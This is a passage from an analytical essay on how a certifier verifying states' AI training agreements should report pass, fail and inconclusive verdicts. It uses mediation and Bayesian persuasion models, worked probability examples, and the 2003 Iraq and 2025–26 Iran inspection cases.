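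Students playing for about $28 are a poor substitute for governments, which have advisers and more time to think. But governments would also find it harder to believe that a mediator was following a published lottery.

### A mediator that inspects

A certifier could gather its own evidence instead of relying on what states say about themselves. Hennigs (2022), in *Mediation, Tax-Compliance and Gerrymandering*, studies a mediator that investigates each side's strength. The mediator decides in advance how precise its evidence will be and commits to passing the result to the opponent. In this model, the mediator cannot propose an unequal split, and a strong state that fights a weak one takes everything the war leaves, so Hennigs's figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

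Suppose again that 40 percent of states are strong and that war leaves 70 percent of the prize intact. If the mediator reports nothing, war breaks out 64 percent of the time. If it reports the whole truth, strong states stop fighting each other but attack every weak opponent, and war breaks out 48 percent of the time. The best policy is to report every strong state and half of the weak ones as strong. A state told that its opponent is strong then believes there is a 57 percent chance that this is true, which is just enough to deter it, and the rate of war falls to 24 percent.

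This mediator never has to walk away, because it does not need to reward anyone for telling the truth, but it still has to stick to its rule after seeing the evidence. Hennigs also finds that the weak states get all the benefit, while the strong ones do no better than if the mediator had told them nothing.

Telling both sides has a precedent. During the 1970s and 1980s, American aircraft monitored Israel's agreements with Egypt and Syria, and Hennigs notes that both parties to each agreement received the pictures. Those flights checked whether the parties were keeping their promises, which is closer to a certifier's job than measuring their strength would be.

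### Passing a violator to prevent an attack

In these models, a state attacks if it learns that its opponent is weak. State B would attack if it learned that State A was breaking the agreement. A certifier that copied the mediators would therefore hide some violations.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) explains why this could work even on a recipient who knows about it. In its example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and the judge wants the right verdict. Both initially think guilt is 30 percent likely, so suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty. If the prosecutor designs an investigation that points to guilt for all 30 and for just under 30 of the 70 innocent defendants, the judge should convict whenever it points to guilt, because the defendant is then slightly more likely to be guilty than innocent. The judge convicts nearly 60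 defendants, despite knowing exactly how the investigation works.

A certifier whose only aim was to prevent attacks could do the same. Suppose 200 of 1,000 states are in violation, the certifier's inspections are perfect, and State B's action threshold is 10 percent. An honest certifier would fail all 200 violators, and State B would attack them. If the certifier instead passed 88 of them along with the 800 complying states, a state with a pass would be 9.9 percent likely to be in violation. State B would accept every pass, and attacks would fall from 200 to 112.

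But State B would gain almost nothing from such a certifier. Suppose an attack counts as a loss of 1 to State B and a violation that it leaves alone counts as a loss of 10, the ratio that gives a threshold of 10 percent. Without a certifier, State B would attack all 1,000 states and lose 1,000. With an honest certifier, it would lose 200. The shading certifier would prevent attacks by letting 88 dangerous programs continue, and State B would lose 880 from those programs and 112 from the attacks it still made, for a total of 992. No government would knowingly admit inspectors to its own program in exchange for so small a gain.

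The rule might also encourage more violations. In *Mediation and Strategic Militarization*, Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2012) study a similar danger, that mediation could encourage states to arm because strong states get better settlements on average. They add a first stage to the mediation model in which states decide whether to arm. They find that mediation still does as well for the two states as an ideal institution that could enforce its settlements and took the effect on arming into account.

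This result is less comforting for AI because a certifier is there to stop the forbidden training run itself. A mediator wants to stop a war, and arming matters mainly because it is costly and affects who would win. Under the shading rule, State A would know that a violator had a 44 percent chance of a pass. If that tempted more states to cheat and the share of violators rose from 20 to 30 percent, the certifier could pass only about a quarter of the violators before its passes stopped reassuring State B.

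### When a pass stops being believed

Even this limited shading works only if State B believes that the certifier follows its announced rule. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) studies a recipient who has such doubts. In its example, a country's leader orders a central bank report to persuade a firm to invest. The firm can invest 2, 1 or nothing, and would invest 1 without a report. If the firm is sure the bank is independent, the leader's best report is deliberately imprecise and brings an average investment of 1.5. If the firm thinks there is a one-third chance that the leader dictated the result, the report has to reveal everything, and the average falls to 1.33. With any more doubt, no report can raise the average above 1.

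The same logic applies to the certifier with perfect inspections. Suppose again that State A may have bribed it to report a pass.

| State B's estimate that the certifier follows its rule | Share of violators it can deliberately pass and still reassure State B |
|---|---|
| 100% | 44% |
| 80% | 31% |
| 60% | 7% |
| 50% | None, because State B would attack even after an honest certifier's pass |

A certifier has to be more candid if State B does not fully trust it. Lipnowski and colleagues show that a small loss of credibility can cause a sudden collapse in an institution's ability to persuade, although this rarely happens when a fully trusted institution first comes into doubt. A new certifier working between two hostile powers would start with much less than full trust, so it would have little or no room to shade its findings.

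Secret shading would be worse. If State B believed that the certifier's inspections were perfect and its reports honest, it would take a pass to mean no risk. If it then discovered the rule, it would have to treat every pass, including past ones, as leaving a risk of about 10 percent, which is already the point at which it would attack. It might also wonder what else the certifier had hidden.

Some experimental evidence suggests that trust matters this much. In *When Does Mediation Work?*, Brunetti, Ferreira and Tarroux had pairs of people bargain after a task that left it unclear whether the better performer had worked harder or been luckier. Adding a neutral mediator did not systematically produce more agreements, but in the preliminary results, people who trusted the mediator agreed more often and more quickly than those who bargained without one. This may partly be because trusting people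 are easier to bargain with.

### What a certifier could safely keep back

A certifier can withhold information without distorting its verdict. While checking a claim about training runs, it might learn that one substation powers State A's largest data hall. State B's action threshold falls when an attack looks more likely to succeed, so leaving the substation out of the report could prevent an attack without hiding a violation. This omission is the closest parallel to the mediator who does not reveal that a state is weak.

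The parallel does not hold for information about how advanced State A's program is. In the mediation models, strength deters an attack, so it helps to make a weak state look as if it might be strong. In AI, State B fears what State A may become, so it has reason to attack if State A's program seems close to producing a decisive lead, but not if the program is years behind. If the certifier blurs the difference, State B could become more willing to attack a state that poses no threat. The most dangerous finding to report would be that State A's program is easy to stop today but will be unstoppable next year.

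If the certifier mentioned State A's progress only when the news was calming, State B would soon notice the pattern. Once State B knew that the certifier always said "far behind" when that was true, it could infer from silence that State A was not far behind. The two states would therefore have to decide in advance whether every report covers progress or none does.

Confidentiality could also improve the inspection itself. A certifier still relies on State A for lists of sites, explanations of faults and honest answers from staff. If the certifier passes everything to State B, as the no-filter rule in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would require, State A has a reason to hide embarrassing weaknesses even when it has complied. The Columbia players were much readier to admit weakness to a mediator than to an opponent, and this was the part of the theory that held up. State A might tell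 the certifier about a failed backup generator if it knew State B would not find out.

The safest arrangement would be for the certifier to publish a list of subjects it never reports, such as power connections, cooling and guard schedules. State B would know what kind of information it was missing, and the certifier could not use the list to hide a violation. A listed subject can still become evidence about the claim, as it did when State A blamed a cooling failure for the 14 days in March when its monitors recorded nothing. The certifier could tell State B that an equipment fault might explain the gap, and how much of that explanation it had confirmed, without saying which equipment had failed.

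## Whether an ambiguous verdict can bring on an attack

If the certifier reports only that an equipment fault might explain the gap in State A's records, State B still has to judge how likely that explanation is. It may have to do so during a crisis, with advisers who already want to attack.

An ambiguous statement can lead to an attack even if it does not make State B more suspicious. In the model used so far, State B attacks if it thinks the probability of a violation is above 10 percent, and its estimate before it hears from the certifier is 20 percent. If the statement leaves that estimate unchanged, State B attacks.

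### Where the ambiguity comes from

A middle grade such as "inconclusive" is the obvious source of ambiguity, especially since readers disagree about what such words mean. A late or missing certificate can be worse. If a certificate due on July 1 has not arrived by July 10, State B cannot tell whether State A shut the inspectors out, the certifier is checking something suspicious, or someone fell ill. A fail verdict without reasons doesn't show how serious the failure is, because it could refer to late paperwork or a forbidden training run.

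A split panel can look more alarming than it should. Suppose three inspectors judge a case independently and each is wrong 10 percent of the time. They will disagree in 27 percent of cases, although the majority will be right in 97 percent. If two of the three pass State A, State B should lower its estimate of the chance of a violation from 20 percent to 2.7 percent. But people in State B who oppose the agreement could quote the dissenting inspector for years.

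The hardest ambiguity to remove is technical. In the design described in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, the records State A produces for an audit must match the hashes its monitors made earlier. A mismatch could mean that State A altered the records, that a cosmic ray flipped a bit in a computer's memory, or that the evaluation software misjudged an unusual case. The paper calls the difficulty of telling which of these happened the attribution problem.

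Computers can also produce different results without any cheating, because AI chips round off at each step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Baker and colleagues think engineers can remove such differences fairly easily, for instance by using whole numbers. Hardware errors would remain, but they are rare. At the highest rate Baker and colleagues cite, about 30 memory errors per billion device-hours, a hall with 200,000 chips would have about 26 errors in six months.

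Baker and colleagues suggest repeating any calculation that gives a large discrepancy. This would resolve discrepancies caused by errors in the certifier's own machines. But if the error occurred in State A's hall in March, every repetition would differ from the record, just as it would if State A had forged it. The certifier would then have to look at the pattern of discrepancies. Random errors should be few and scattered, whereas a hidden training run should affect many records from the same chips.

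### What to do with an inconclusive result

Suppose the certifier's inspections can end in three ways. The table gives invented results for 1,000 states that look as suspicious to State B as State A does. Of these, 200 are in violation.

| Result | Complying states | Violating states | Chance that a state with this result is in violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 680 (85%) | 20 (10%) | 2.9% |
| Inconclusive | 96 (12%) | 60 (30%) | 38% |
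| Fail | 24 (3%) | 120 (60%) | 83% |

State B would attack after either a fail or an inconclusive result, so it would attack 30 percent of the time. It would attack 120 innocent states, 96 of them after an inconclusive result.

The certifier could avoid this by never reporting that a result was inconclusive. It would have to call such results either passes or fails.

| How the certifier reports inconclusive results | Chance of a violation after a pass | States attacked | Innocent states attacked | Violators that pass |
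|---|---|---|---|---|
| As inconclusive | 2.9% | 300 | 120 | 10% |
| As passes | 9.3% | 144 | 24 | 40% |
| As fails | 2.9% | 300 | 120 | 10% |

Calling inconclusive results passes more than halves the number of attacks, to about 14 percent, but lets 40 percent of violators through. If State B again counts an attack as a loss of 1 and a violation it leaves alone as a loss of 10, it loses 944 under this rule. It would lose 500 if the certifier reported the inconclusive results openly, and 1,000 with no certifier.

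The lenient rule is also sensitive to small changes in State B's original estimate. If that estimate were 22 percent instead of 20, State B's estimate after a pass would be 10.4 percent, and State B would attack all 1,000 states. The rule also gives State A less reason to comply. Cheating raises a state's risk of attack by 75 percentage points (from 15 to 90 percent) when State B attacks after every inconclusive result, but by only 57 points (from 3 to 60 percent) under the lenient rule.

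If the certifier reports doubtful cases as fails, attacks return to 30 percent, and State B cannot tell which of the states that failed carry only a 38 percent risk.

A better choice is to keep the third result and investigate further the states that receive it. Suppose a follow-up clears 90 percent of the innocent states with inconclusive results and wrongly clears 10 percent of the guilty ones. A cleared state would then be 6.5 percent likely to be in violation, so State B would not attack it. State B would attack 208 states, of which 34 would be innocent, and its loss would fall to 468. This works only if State B is willing to wait for the follow-up.

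In these examples, State B would have attacked if there had been no certifier, so an inconclusive result fails to prevent an attack but does not cause one. An inconclusive result can cause an attack if State B initially thinks a violation is unlikely. If State B put the likelihood at only 5 percent, it would leave State A alone, but an inconclusive result would raise its estimate to 11.6 percent, just over the threshold for attacking. An innocent State A would have increased its risk of attack from zero to 15 percent by admitting inspectors. A state whose rival is not yet worried therefore has a good reason to settle what will follow an inconclusive result before it admits inspectors.

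### One false alarm in twenty inspections

A certifier that inspects four times a year completes twenty rounds in five years. If a complying state has a 3 percent chance of a false fail in each round, its chance of at least one false fail in five years is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or 46 percent. Its chance of at least one fail or inconclusive result is 96 percent. To keep the five-year risk of any false fail below 5 percent, the certifier would need a false-fail rate of about a quarter of 1 percent per round.

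A good record gives an innocent state only limited protection against a mistaken fail. Suppose years of passes have brought State B's estimate down to 2 percent. One fail would raise it to 29 percent. The fail would probably be wrong, but State B's estimate would still be nearly three times its threshold.

Coe and Vaynman leave false alarms out of their model of arms control. They expect that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their conclusions much, but that a higher rate would make an agreement harder to sustain, because a state that complied might be punished anyway.

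The certifier could require two failed tests before issuing a fail. If the tests were independent, which would require separate equipment, the false-fail rate would drop from 3 percent to 0.09 percent per round, and the chance of at least one false fail over twenty rounds would be less than 2 percent. But only 36 percent of violators would fail, instead of 60 percent.

### Causing, hastening or justifying an attack

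These calculations assume that State B waits for the verdict before deciding whether to attack, but real governments may decide first. A verdict causes an attack if the attacker would otherwise have held back. If the attack would have come later anyway, the verdict hastens it, and if it would have come at the same time, the verdict only gives the attacker a justification.

The date of the decision to attack is the best evidence for telling these apart, because a verdict cannot have persuaded a government before the government heard it. But plans can change, so later findings may still have mattered even if the decision came early.

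A public fail can matter even if State B uses it only as a justification. If the fail persuaded State B's allies to support an attack they would otherwise have punished, and this cut what State B would lose by attacking by a third, its threshold for attacking would fall from 10 percent to 6.7 percent. A verdict that State B used only as a justification in one crisis could therefore make the next attack easier to start.

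### Iraq in 2003

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, inspectors from UNMOVIC, a United Nations commission, searched for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Their head, Hans Blix, gave the Security Council an ambiguous account on February 14. *Briefing of the Security Council* (Blix, 2003) reported that more than 400 inspections at over 300 sites had found no weapons of mass destruction, only a small number of empty chemical munitions. But Iraq had not accounted for many other banned weapons, and one document suggested that about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were missing. Blix told the Council that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist," but he did not exclude the possibility.

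UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues*, dated March 6, 2003, set out about 100 open questions in 29 groups. Most were open because Iraq had not provided convincing evidence, and only a few because the evidence contradicted Iraq's account. The next day, Blix told the Council that settling them would take months. Members drew opposite conclusions from his briefing. According to the United Nations summary, some insisted that Iraq had not decided to comply and had taken its recent disarmament steps only because of the threat of force.

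The invasion began within two weeks. Iraq turned out to have no such weapons. Coe and Vaynman explain that it had blocked earlier inspections to protect Saddam Hussein, its president, from American attempts to overthrow him. The office that hid the weapons programs also guarded Saddam, so inspectors who investigated how the programs were hidden would also have learned about his security. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, although some intelligence analysts pointed out the other motive.

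American intelligence had also concluded, without much direct evidence, that the programs continued. Analysts reasoned that Iraq was so skilled at concealment that they should expect a lack of evidence. A government that reasons this way can learn very little from inspections that find nothing. If it thinks a violation is 80 percent likely and expects a violator to hide everything from inspectors 90 percent of the time, a clean inspection lowers its estimate only to 78 percent.

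It is hard to show that the ambiguity caused the war. The clearest evidence against it is that the invasion went ahead despite a nuclear finding that was much closer to a pass. The IAEA, which handled the nuclear inspections, reported no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons program. Coe and Vaynman believe that fully open inspections would have satisfied the United States and avoided the war. They may be right, but the reaction to the nuclear finding gives reason to doubt that Washington would have changed its mind enough. The open questions did give supporters of the war an argument, and they left opponents without a clear pass to point to.

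### Iran in 2025 and 2026

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board of governors, made up of member states, found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. Israel attacked the next day. At first sight, the verdict appears to have brought on the attack.

The IAEA resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), contained two findings. It gave Iran a plain fail for not cooperating over nuclear material and activities at several undeclared sites. It was inconclusive on whether Iran had diverted material to weapons, because the agency was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion of nuclear material". The board was also split, with three members voting against, 11 abstaining and two not voting, according to DW.

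But Israel had decided to attack long before the vote. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said he authorized the operation in November 2024 and first scheduled it for April 2025, according to Telangana Today's *Operation Rising Lion*. Shih, Strobel and Mekhennet interviewed officials for the Washington Post's *Benjamin Netanyahu decided on Iran war last year* and found that senior Israeli officials had decided by March to strike by June at the latest, partly because Iran would have rebuilt its air defenses by the second half of the year. The final go-ahead came on June 9, three days before the vote, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed by TASS.

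Other explanations fit the timing better than the resolution does. The BESA Center's *The Israel–Iran War* points to the readiness of the Israeli air force and the deadline President Trump had set for a negotiated agreement. The Washington Post reporters add that Israel risked discovery of the drones and missile launchers it had smuggled into Iran.

The Jewish Chronicle's *Why Israel attacked Iran* disagrees and lists the resolution first among recent developments that made Israel's need to act more urgent. The vote could not have prompted a decision made on June 9, unless Israel expected the result. But the findings behind the resolution came out before the final go-ahead and might have hastened the attack. According to Just Security's *Why War?*, the IAEA reported in late May that Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade, had grown by nearly half since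 February. The attack had been postponed once before, when Trump opened talks with Iran, so a reassuring report might have helped those who wanted to postpone it again.

Uncertainty about Iran's program clearly influenced Israel, even if the verdict did not. One official told Shih, Strobel and Mekhennet that Iran might make a dash for a weapon when "there is no way for us to notice". American and Israeli intelligence agencies both believed that Iran's leader had not ordered a bomb, but Israel feared it would find out too late if he did. A certifier could ease that fear only by showing that it would detect a change soon enough, which is a different claim from certifying that no violation has happened so far.

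Afterwards, Israel did use the verdict to justify the attack. Israel's *Operation "Rising Lion" and the Iranian nuclear program and ballistic missiles threat* (2025), a paper it sent to a UN disarmament conference, cites the resolution and quotes its inconclusive finding in the same sentence as the fail verdict. The paper omits the board's support for a diplomatic solution. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, had already called it "absolutely absurd" to treat a report by the agency as a green light for an attack, according to The National (2025). Ynet's *IAEA chief, after Iran threat* reports that he also told CNN that military action was a political decision unrelated to the agency's findings. A certifier can say this repeatedly, but it can't control how governments use its words.

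The failing verdict also provoked Iran into announcing a new enrichment site and better centrifuges at an existing one, DW reports. A state angered by a verdict may therefore act in ways that make the original suspicion look justified.

Nearly the same sequence occurred eight months later. On February 27, 2026, the IAEA reported that it could not verify whether Iran had stopped enriching uranium or how much it still had, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify*. The United States and Israel attacked the next day. Trump said publicly that Iran had tried to rebuild its nuclear program but presented no evidence, according to Arms Control Association's *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks*. Grossi said a few days later that the agency saw no structured weapons program. CSIS's *Operation Epic Fury and the Remnants of Iran’s Nuclear Program* describes strikes on a far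 wider range of targets than the American attack on key nuclear sites the previous June. A campaign of that size takes more than a day to prepare, so the report is unlikely to have caused it.

The earlier attack helped create the later uncertainty. According to the Arms Control Association, the IAEA was due to inspect a newly declared enrichment site at Esfahan on June 13, 2025, but Israel attacked that day and the visit was canceled. Iran then refused the agency access to key sites, and inspectors lost track of the enriched uranium. The agency still lacked access in June 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Raises 'Proliferation' Fears Over Iran Sites* (2026). An attack on State A's data halls could likewise leave State B knowing less than before, because the inspectors would be gone and State A would have more reason to hide its remaining chips.

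### Attacks without verdicts and verdicts without attacks

On September 6, 2007, Israel destroyed a reactor near Deir ez-Zur in Syria. The IAEA had issued no verdict on the reactor, and Israel did not need one because it relied on its own judgment. According to Monash Lens' *Israel's attack on Iran* (2025), the reactor was built to a North Korean design and could have produced plutonium for a bomb. The strike followed the Begin Doctrine, named after the prime minister who ordered the bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Under that doctrine, Israel attacks an enemy's nuclear program before it can produce a weapon.

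When the IAEA's board first found Iran in non-compliance in 2005, no open Israeli attack followed for nearly 20 years, until June 2025. Alfapress' *UN* notes that the board's 2025 finding was the first since 2005. The two findings were similar, but Iran's situation had changed. By 2025 it had a large stock of highly enriched uranium, and Israel had destroyed much of its air defense and weakened Iran's allies. Iran's vulnerability and how soon it could build a bomb explain the different outcomes better than the wording of the verdicts does.

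These cases suggest that a fail is neither necessary nor sufficient for an attack. They are better evidence that governments use verdicts to justify their decisions than that verdicts change those decisions. But the evidence has a serious gap, because if a clear pass prevented a crisis, there is no attack to study. The attackers were also much stronger than their targets. Two nuclear-armed rivals would have more to lose from an attack, so they might wait for better evidence, and a verdict could influence them more.

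### Rules for silence, notice and reasons

The states can prevent some misunderstandings by agreeing on what the certifier's silence means or, more simply, by requiring it to report on every due date. It would send a pass, a fail or a notice that the inspection is unfinished. In the notice, it would state whether State A had refused access or the certifier itself had caused the delay. A delay caused by the certifier would carry no penalty, and the report would get a new due date.

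Refusing access is harder to deal with. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors could presume that a state that refuses to cooperate is in violation, as in nuclear inspections, or the agreement could treat the refusal itself as a procedural violation. The second option is safer. Iraq obstructed inspectors without having the weapons they were looking for, so a presumption of guilt would have been mistaken. A procedural violation could bring a fixed penalty, such as a limit on the site's power, without anyone declaring that a forbidden training run took place.

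A rule cannot control what State B believes, though. If the penalty for refusing access were lighter than the penalty for failing, guilty states would refuse more often. Suppose 100 of the 200 violators refused, but only 40 of the 800 complying states did. A state that refused would then be 71 percent likely to be in violation, however its refusal was classified under the agreement. The penalty for refusal therefore has to be heavy enough that a guilty state gains nothing by refusing.

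Equipment that stops reporting is easier to deal with than a government that says nothing. In the system overview's design, monitors keep sending hashes to the inspecting side, which would notice if they stopped. The certifier could then ask about the gap while the repair crew was still on site, before a certificate was due. To avoid detection, a cheater would have to make the monitors produce believable false data as well as switch them off.

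Private notice would give State A a chance to correct mistakes before a fail became public. In February 2003, Blix told the Security Council before he told Iraq that experts had just concluded that one type of Iraqi missile could fly farther than the permitted 150 kilometers. An AI certifier could instead give State A, say, 72 hours to review a draft. It should first copy the relevant logs and seal the equipment so that a guilty state could not use the time to destroy evidence.

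State B's leaders should receive the verdict before the public does. The IAEA's board released its resolution on the day of the vote, which left no time for private questions. A few days' notice would let State B's leaders ask the certifier how sure it was before their newspapers and parliament demanded a response. The certifier should still publish the verdict on a fixed date, because State B could otherwise leak a selective version.

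The two states could also agree that neither would attack during the notice period. Such a promise would not stop a government that had already decided to attack, as Israel had when it struck on the day of a planned inspection. But a government that broke the promise could no longer plausibly claim that the verdict had left it no choice.

With every fail, the certifier should give reasons that identify the broken rule, the size of the breach, any innocent explanation it has not excluded, and what State A can do to resolve the problem. UNMOVIC did much of this for Iraq. Each of its 29 groups of questions ended with suggestions for how Iraq could resolve them, partly to protect Iraq from new demands once it had met the old ones. But the document containing these suggestions was dated only two weeks before the invasion. The IAEA's resolution likewise listed four steps for Iran to take and came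 out a day before the attack. The certifier has to give its reasons with the first doubtful finding, while there is still time to act on them.

The certifier should also report a failure to cooperate separately from a forbidden act. It might write: "State A fails on access because it closed one hall to inspectors for six days. It can correct this failure by giving us the hall's logs by March 31. We have no finding on training runs." If State B then told its allies that the certifier had caught State A running a secret program, they could read the verdict and see that the certifier had made no such finding.
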